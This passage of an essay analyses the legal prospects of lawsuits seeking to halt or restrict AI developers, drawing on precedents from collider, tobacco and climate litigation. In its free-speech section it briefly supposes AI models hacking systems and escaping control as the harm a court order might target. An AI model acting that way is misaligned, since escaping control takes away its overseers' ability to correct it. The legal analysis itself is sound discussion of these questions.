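The first of these came from the same San Francisco court. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026) reports that a woman said her ex-boyfriend had used ChatGPT to harass her and that she was in immediate danger. The judge could identify the victim, the threat and the account.

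Overly broad filings have already hurt one attempt to restrain OpenAI. When Musk tried to block its conversion into a for-profit company, a federal judge criticised his filings as vague and broad, according to Law360's *OpenAI Judge Rips Musk's 'Broad' Bid To Block For-Profit* (2025). *OpenAI Wins First Round in Legal Fight With Musk* (Johnivan, 2025) reports that she then refused the order because he hadn't met the "high burden" for a preliminary injunction.

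A company that disobeys an injunction can be punished for contempt, so it has to know what the injunction forbids. A ban on "more capable" models wouldn't make that clear, because a new model might write better software but know less chemistry, or be much safer and slightly cleverer. A judge could instead limit the computing power used in training, which is easier to measure. But in Anthropic's own illustration, algorithms become three times as efficient each year. At that rate, after two years under a fixed limit, a developer could train a model equivalent to one that had needed nine times the computing power.

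The plaintiffs' best answer is that a judge can grant less than they ask for. The ban on AI-directed research is narrower, and it targets the activity that Amodei himself wants the law to subject to speed limits. A judge could also require outside evaluators to approve each new model, as Florida's motion implies. Hetzscholdt thinks the evidence of safety problems is substantial but the case for this particular injunction is much harder to make. A narrower order would be somewhat easier to justify.

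### Legislators and free speech

The developers will say that elected officials should decide whether to halt an industry. California's legislature chose not to forbid any training in SB 53, and the state's governor vetoed a stricter bill in 2024. California judges may also decline to issue an order under the Unfair Competition Law if it would require them to make complex economic policy or supervise a business for years. A judge has another reason to wait because Democrats are about to take control of Congress and are promising regulation.

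The plaintiffs can answer with *Cel-Tech v. Los Angeles Cellular* (1999), in which California's Supreme Court said that a practice is protected from the Unfair Competition Law if a statute permits it, but not merely because no statute forbids it. SB 53 doesn't declare dangerous training lawful. The argument for leaving a problem to regulators is also weaker when no regulator has the power to solve it. The White House accord that OpenAI and Anthropic signed in September has no mandatory timetable or penalties. OpenAI has objected to Florida's suit by arguing that rules should apply to the whole industry rather than one company, but that objection is weaker against a suit that names five developers.

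Free speech is a less certain defence. A developer could argue that a model's answers are speech, so an order against future models would block speech before anyone hears it. In 2025, at an early stage of a case against Character.AI, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold that a chatbot's output was protected speech. The Surveillance Technology Oversight Project's *xAI LLC v. Bonta* (2026) describes xAI's First Amendment challenge to a California law that makes developers summarise their training data. A court refused to suspend the law and xAI appealed, but a duty to disclose data raises different questions from a ban on building models.

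The nonprofits' best reply is *Arcara v. Cloud Books* (1986), in which the Supreme Court let New York close a bookshop because customers were using it for prostitution. The closure stopped the shop from selling books, but the state was acting against conduct unrelated to the books. That reasoning extends reasonably well to an order aimed at hacking and escape, but poorly to an order against every more capable model, which would also prevent a company from releasing a better translator.

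### The colliders

People have asked judges to prevent a global catastrophe before. In March 2008 Walter Wagner and Luis Sancho sued in Hawaii to stop the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, because they feared it would create a black hole or another object that could consume the Earth. CERN, the laboratory that runs it, denied any danger. Its physicists pointed out that cosmic rays had caused more energetic collisions for billions of years without destroying the planet.

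The Hawaii court dismissed the case for lack of jurisdiction, because the United States had paid for less than a tenth of the project. An appeals court agreed in 2010 that the suit couldn't proceed, because a speculative fear of future harm wasn't enough for standing and the American government didn't control CERN. Germany's Constitutional Court rejected a similar complaint the same year. It held that a plaintiff must explain how the experiment might cause the alleged harm, even if that harm is the destruction of the Earth.

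The nonprofits are in a better position on both points, because they have sued the companies that control the models and those companies' own specialists describe how the harm could happen. But nobody can support a developer's 10 percent the way the collider's operators could support their denial with physics. The German court required an explanation of how the harm would occur, and a number from an expert who can't explain it would add very little.

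A developer's admission matters because judges who always deferred to the people who understood a technology would have to take those people's warnings as seriously as their reassurances. No court in the collider cases had to decide what to do if the operator agreed with the plaintiffs about the danger.

### What tobacco and oil companies knew

Tobacco companies knew that cigarettes were dangerous and denied it. In 1998, after internal documents had shown what they knew about addiction and disease, they agreed to pay 46 American states about $206 billion over 25 years and to restrict their advertising. In 2006 a federal judge found that they had deceived the public for decades. She ordered them to stop describing cigarettes as "light" and to publish corrections, but neither her order nor the settlement stopped them from selling cigarettes.

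Mak (2026), in *The lawsuits that could give AI its ‘Big Tobacco’ moment*, describes lawyers applying to AI the strategy used against tobacco companies. In the boldest example, Florida's Attorney General alleges that OpenAI knew ChatGPT was dangerous and asks the court to end a public nuisance. The comparison works best where a company reassured its customers while knowing of the danger, but poorly against Amodei's 25 percent estimate, because he announced the danger himself. Candour protects a developer from a charge of deceit, but it also gives plaintiffs the proof of knowledge that tobacco lawyers had to find in company files.

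American climate suits show how reluctant judges are to set limits for an industry. In *American Electric Power v. Connecticut* (2011), several states asked federal courts to cap five power companies' greenhouse gas emissions. The Supreme Court unanimously refused because Congress had given that job to the Environmental Protection Agency. No equivalent agency regulates AI developers, so the nonprofits can argue that their case is different. Later climate plaintiffs have mostly asked for money instead. In 2023 Hawaii's Supreme Court let Honolulu's suit proceed against oil companies for allegedly concealing what they knew about climate change.

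The closest precedent for the order the nonprofits want is a 2021 ruling by a Dutch court in The Hague, which ordered Shell to cut the carbon emissions from its business and products by 45 percent by 2030. In 2024 an appeals court agreed that Shell had a duty to limit its emissions, but cancelled the order. It found no scientific consensus on the percentage by which a single company must cut its emissions. It also thought that if Shell stopped reselling other producers' fuel, competitors would take over the trade and emissions wouldn't fall.

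An AI developer would make the same two arguments, that nobody can say how much restraint one company owes and that rivals would replace it if it stopped. The nonprofits have weakened the second argument by suing five leading developers together, and companies that obey a court order aren't making an illegal agreement. But the order wouldn't bind Chinese developers or smaller American ones. To get a halt, the nonprofits would need evidence, beyond the executives' estimates, that stopping these five companies would lower the total risk.
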